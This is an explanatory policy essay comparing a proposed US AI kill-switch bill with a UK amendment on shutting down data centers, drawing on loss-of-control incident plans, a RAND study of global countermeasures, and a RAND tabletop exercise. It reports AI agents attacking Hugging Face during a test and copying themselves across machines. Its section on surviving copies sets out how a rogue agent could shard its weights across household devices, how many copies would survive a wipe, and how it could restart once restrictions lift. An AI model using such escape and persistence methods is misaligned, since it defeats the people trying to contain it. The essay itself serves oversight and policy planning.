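A company can switch off its own machines at any time, but a government may have to use a law written for another purpose. In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors of that bill, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, complain that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because of the models' hacking abilities. Their statement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a remedy for that episode and for the attack on Hugging Face.

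The bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill, would go further in one respect by letting a minister close whole data centers.

| | American bill | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What an order could stop | A company's AI model | A data center, or AI systems that it runs |
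| Who could give the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of State, a senior minister |
| What must have happened | An incident such as loss of control, outside structured testing | A security or operational failure involving AI that the minister reasonably believes poses a catastrophic risk |
| Preparation | Companies must keep the ability to stop the model | Sites must have shutdown equipment, secure communication channels and regular drills |
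| Challenge | A company can appeal, but the order stays in force meanwhile | After direct enforcement, the operator can ask the High Court to change or cancel the requirements |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Breaking the rules is a criminal offense |

Neither proposal would be much use against a copy of a model on rented servers. The American bill applies to companies that offer a model to others, earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and operate a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. A small cloud firm that unknowingly rents servers to a rogue agent would not qualify. If the agent ran an open-weight model, its developer could obey the order on its own servers without affecting the copy. Lieu's argument in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) is about "advanced closed-weight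 models", the kind the bill suits best.

The British amendment might not cover a rogue copy that nobody offers to the public, even if it was running in a building the minister could otherwise close. The amendment defines an AI system that a data center uses or deploys as one available to many people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. It would also only allow the government to create the shutdown power through regulations, not create that power itself.

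The American bill might not have covered either of the episodes that prompted it, despite its sponsors' description. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill defines one kind of structured testing as requiring a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the Internet. It is also unclear whether an order could cover a research model that OpenAI never offered to customers. In Anthropic's case, the concern was about what the models could do, but the Secretary can use the emergency power only after determining that an incident has occurred.

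The deadlines are also too long for this purpose. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were connected to the Hugging Face attack, so it could have waited until August 4 to report it. A 500-gigabyte model can leave a data center over a fast connection in about an hour. An emergency order would come in time only if the company alerted the government early or officials learned of the problem some other way.

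The fines may not be large enough either. The maximum of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by obeying the order than it would pay in fines for ignoring it, though the government could also take the company to court.

Neither power is in force. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the American bill, H.R. 9917, as in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed the British amendment and worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, which published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The House of Commons debated it in June alongside many other proposals, according to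 Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It was not a government amendment, and amendments from outside the government rarely become law unless ministers accept them.

### Closing one data center and closing many

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, is a plan for the most serious incidents, in which regaining control would be extremely costly. It sorts responses into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they disrupt.

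| Class | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, restricted environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Shutting down clusters or cloud regions, cutting networks, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
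| 2 | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in many countries at once, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

Accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, call for automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market plunges. The breakers should be quick to reset, and if they break, they should leave the system disconnected. OpenAI's Control Room follows the same principle. A hostile AI adapts to what people do, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

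Class 0 allows closing at most one data center. Gruetzemacher thinks closing just two or three would rarely make sense, because an incident too big for one facility would probably involve many coordinating agents or copies in many places. The response would therefore go from one data center straight to whole cloud regions or national networks. The OpenAI incident fits Class 0, since the company could stop the models on its own computers.

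The jump may depend more on whether people know where the agent is running than on how far it has spread. The chain of copies in Palisade Research's test occupied only four machines, and someone with their addresses could have ended it with a few phone calls. Without the addresses, the authorities would have had to choose between closing many uninvolved data centers and letting the chain grow. Good records of who is renting which accelerators could therefore keep some incidents from needing a Class 1 response.

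A Class 1 response also works only if the agent depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it has not yet established backup hardware and still needs computers that investigators can identify. That is the best time to cut off data centers. Later, the agent may have spread to consumer devices and to businesses the planners overlooked.

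The plan sets the threshold for each class at roughly the damage that the response itself would do. That is a sensible starting point, but officials would have to decide before they knew how large the threat was or whether it was real. Suppose they thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a suspected agent existed, and that closing a cloud region would stop it completely. To justify closing it, the harm they expected from a real agent would have to be at least ten times the damage from the closure. Waiting for better evidence would improve their odds of being right but give the agent time to copy itself.

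Governments can also prepare in advance to reduce the harm a shutdown would cause. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food supplies, then medicine and backup power, so that leaders would be more willing to act and a hostile AI would have more reason to believe they would. The plan also calls for power stations to keep a physical off switch under human control that software cannot override. It reserves a Class 2 shutdown for when humanity is about to lose control permanently, because such a shutdown would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

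### Copies that restart when service returns

Some copies of the AI may survive containment, so Gruetzemacher wants people to neutralize the threat before restoring service. Otherwise, they would return to roughly the same situation as before the shutdown, except that a hostile AI may have learned from the attempt.

In one scenario in the plan, an agent prepares by splitting its weights into pieces and storing them on many household devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When reports suggest that restrictions are ending, the program reconnects the pieces and restarts the model.

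A smaller model needs fewer devices to survive a wipe. Suppose an agent splits 500 gigabytes of weights into one-gigabyte pieces and stores one piece on each device, and people later wipe half of all devices at random. To keep the chance of losing any piece below 1%, the agent would need 16 copies of each piece, on 8,000 devices in total. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits whole on an ordinary disk. Seven copies on separate devices would keep the chance of losing it below 1%, because only one copy has to survive.

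Restarting the AI would be harder than hiding it. If the 500 pieces ran in a chain across 500 homes, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between each piece and the next, the network alone would add 25 seconds to every token. The small program could more practically gather the pieces on one rented server. It therefore matters a great deal who can rent a server in the first weeks after a shutdown, and in what order data centers come back online.

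Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers might restart in a safe mode while people look for surviving copies. Similarly, the British amendment would require an incident report and steps to prevent a recurrence before a site could reopen. The American bill would make a company preserve the model's weights. Investigators need the weights, but keeping them means protecting one more copy. The surest method in Gruetzemacher's plan is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the networks and computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose that unless the AI had already done almost unimaginable damage.

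### Could people shut down the whole Internet?

If an agent has spread around the world, closing a few data centers won't stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, looks at three measures that might work everywhere: shutting down the Internet, nuclear explosions in space, and AI programs that fight the agent. The study includes only measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. It leaves out cutting power to data centers because that would be too local, so its pessimistic conclusions don't cover that option.

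The Internet consists of many independent networks and has no central switch. The networks exchange announcements of which addresses each can reach. If the biggest backbone companies all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the Internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems might detect and reverse such a drastic change. Vermeer also thinks a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

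The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks like an easier target. Twelve organizations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If those servers were shut down, it might take a day before most lookups failed, because other computers keep copies of the addresses. Even then, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. People depend on the names much more than software does, so the shutdown could hurt the defenders more than the AI.

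Physical disconnection would be harder to get around, but there is a lot to disconnect. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks swap traffic, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Closing the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points and cutting important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would still carry some. A thorough disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

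Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an agent, though the agent would probably keep spreading. A slower Internet would hinder the copying of large models far more than coordination among existing copies. Over a surviving link of 10 megabits per second, sending 500 gigabytes of weights would take 4.6 days, while sending another copy a 1,000-token message of about four kilobytes would take a few thousandths of a second.

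All these measures would contain the agent without removing it. People would have to hunt for the remaining copies with little or no Internet, while payments, public safety and much industrial equipment were failing.

### Nuclear explosions and AI hunters

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics over a wide area. The strongest effects would cover about 100,000 square kilometers per explosion. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometers, would take roughly 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. One country's data centers are a much smaller target, and the study assumes that enough weapons would be available to cover them.

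That contrast supports the argument that data centers are a practical place to intervene, but it doesn't make the weapon a good choice. Data centers may be among the better-protected buildings, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and nobody can be sure how much equipment inside would fail. The power grid and everything else within roughly 180 kilometers are more exposed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back. Vermeer suggests that if the targets are known, authorities might prefer to cut power to a group of data centers or a region.

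The remaining option is to fight the agent with other programs. One kind would spread to the same computers and use up their processing time, and another would find and delete copies of the agent. Vermeer considers these more promising than the other two options but highly speculative, since a program able to beat a rogue AI might be hard to control. Gruetzemacher sees them mainly as a way to clean up after containment, because they act too slowly to stop an emergency.

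A rogue agent has to find hardware wherever it can, while the people hunting it could use entire data centers. A government that shut down every large data center would lose this big advantage, and would also disable the AI models that companies use to find and fix security holes. It would do better to keep some well-guarded sites running for the defenders.

### An exercise in which nobody knew who was attacking

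*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the U.S. president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

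The players' preferred responses depended on who had launched the attack, and many of them were incompatible. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly ask China for close cooperation while mobilizing against it.

The players thought isolating data centers that might be compromised was one of the few steps worth taking no matter who was to blame. But in all four runs they questioned whether the government could switch off large numbers of vulnerable machines, and they wanted a list of what to unplug first. Some also worried that the agents would have compromised ordinary communications, a problem the British amendment's secure channels are meant to address.

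The players also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. The scenario also guaranteed that the agents would spread, so the players could not stop them early.

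However, the uncertainty about the attacker was realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect its agents to the attack, even though it had been running them on its own computers. An agent running on stolen or rented machines could be much harder to identify, especially if it tried to make investigators blame another country.

### Shutting down AI in several countries at once

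Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the plan includes little on international coordination, and that no country could manage a widely distributed incident alone without violating other countries' sovereignty. Palisade's copies crossed borders faster than governments with no prior arrangements could probably agree on whom to contact.

National powers could cover some of this gap if countries designed them to fit together. The American bill applies to companies, and its text doesn't limit a shutdown to servers in the United States, so an order to OpenAI or Google might also stop their models abroad. Because the British amendment covers facilities, it could apply to a data center in Britain even if a foreign company owned the model running there. Neither would help with a site such as Horinger, which only China can order switched off.

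In every run of the RAND exercise, the players considered cooperation with China vital once they knew they were facing a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted a private channel between the two governments before any crisis. The channel would have to carry more than warnings, because a government asked to close its best data centers would want evidence that the agent existed and some assurance that its rival was closing comparable sites instead of using the emergency to get ahead.

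Vermeer concludes that planning with other countries in advance would give the United States better options than acting alone, since each government could act quickly on its own territory. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also mentions negotiating agreements beforehand to shut systems down in several countries at once. To be useful within hours, such an agreement would have to settle who can raise the alarm, what evidence they must share, which sites close first and who decides when they reopen.

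*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving current safe uses available. The treaty could still make an emergency shutdown easier if governments already had a shared register of large clusters and inspectors who knew the sites. Getting countries to join would be difficult because they would give up a possible military and economic advantage. A plan limited to emergencies would require countries to give up less, but if a few refused to take part, a rogue agent could still have all the accelerators it needed.
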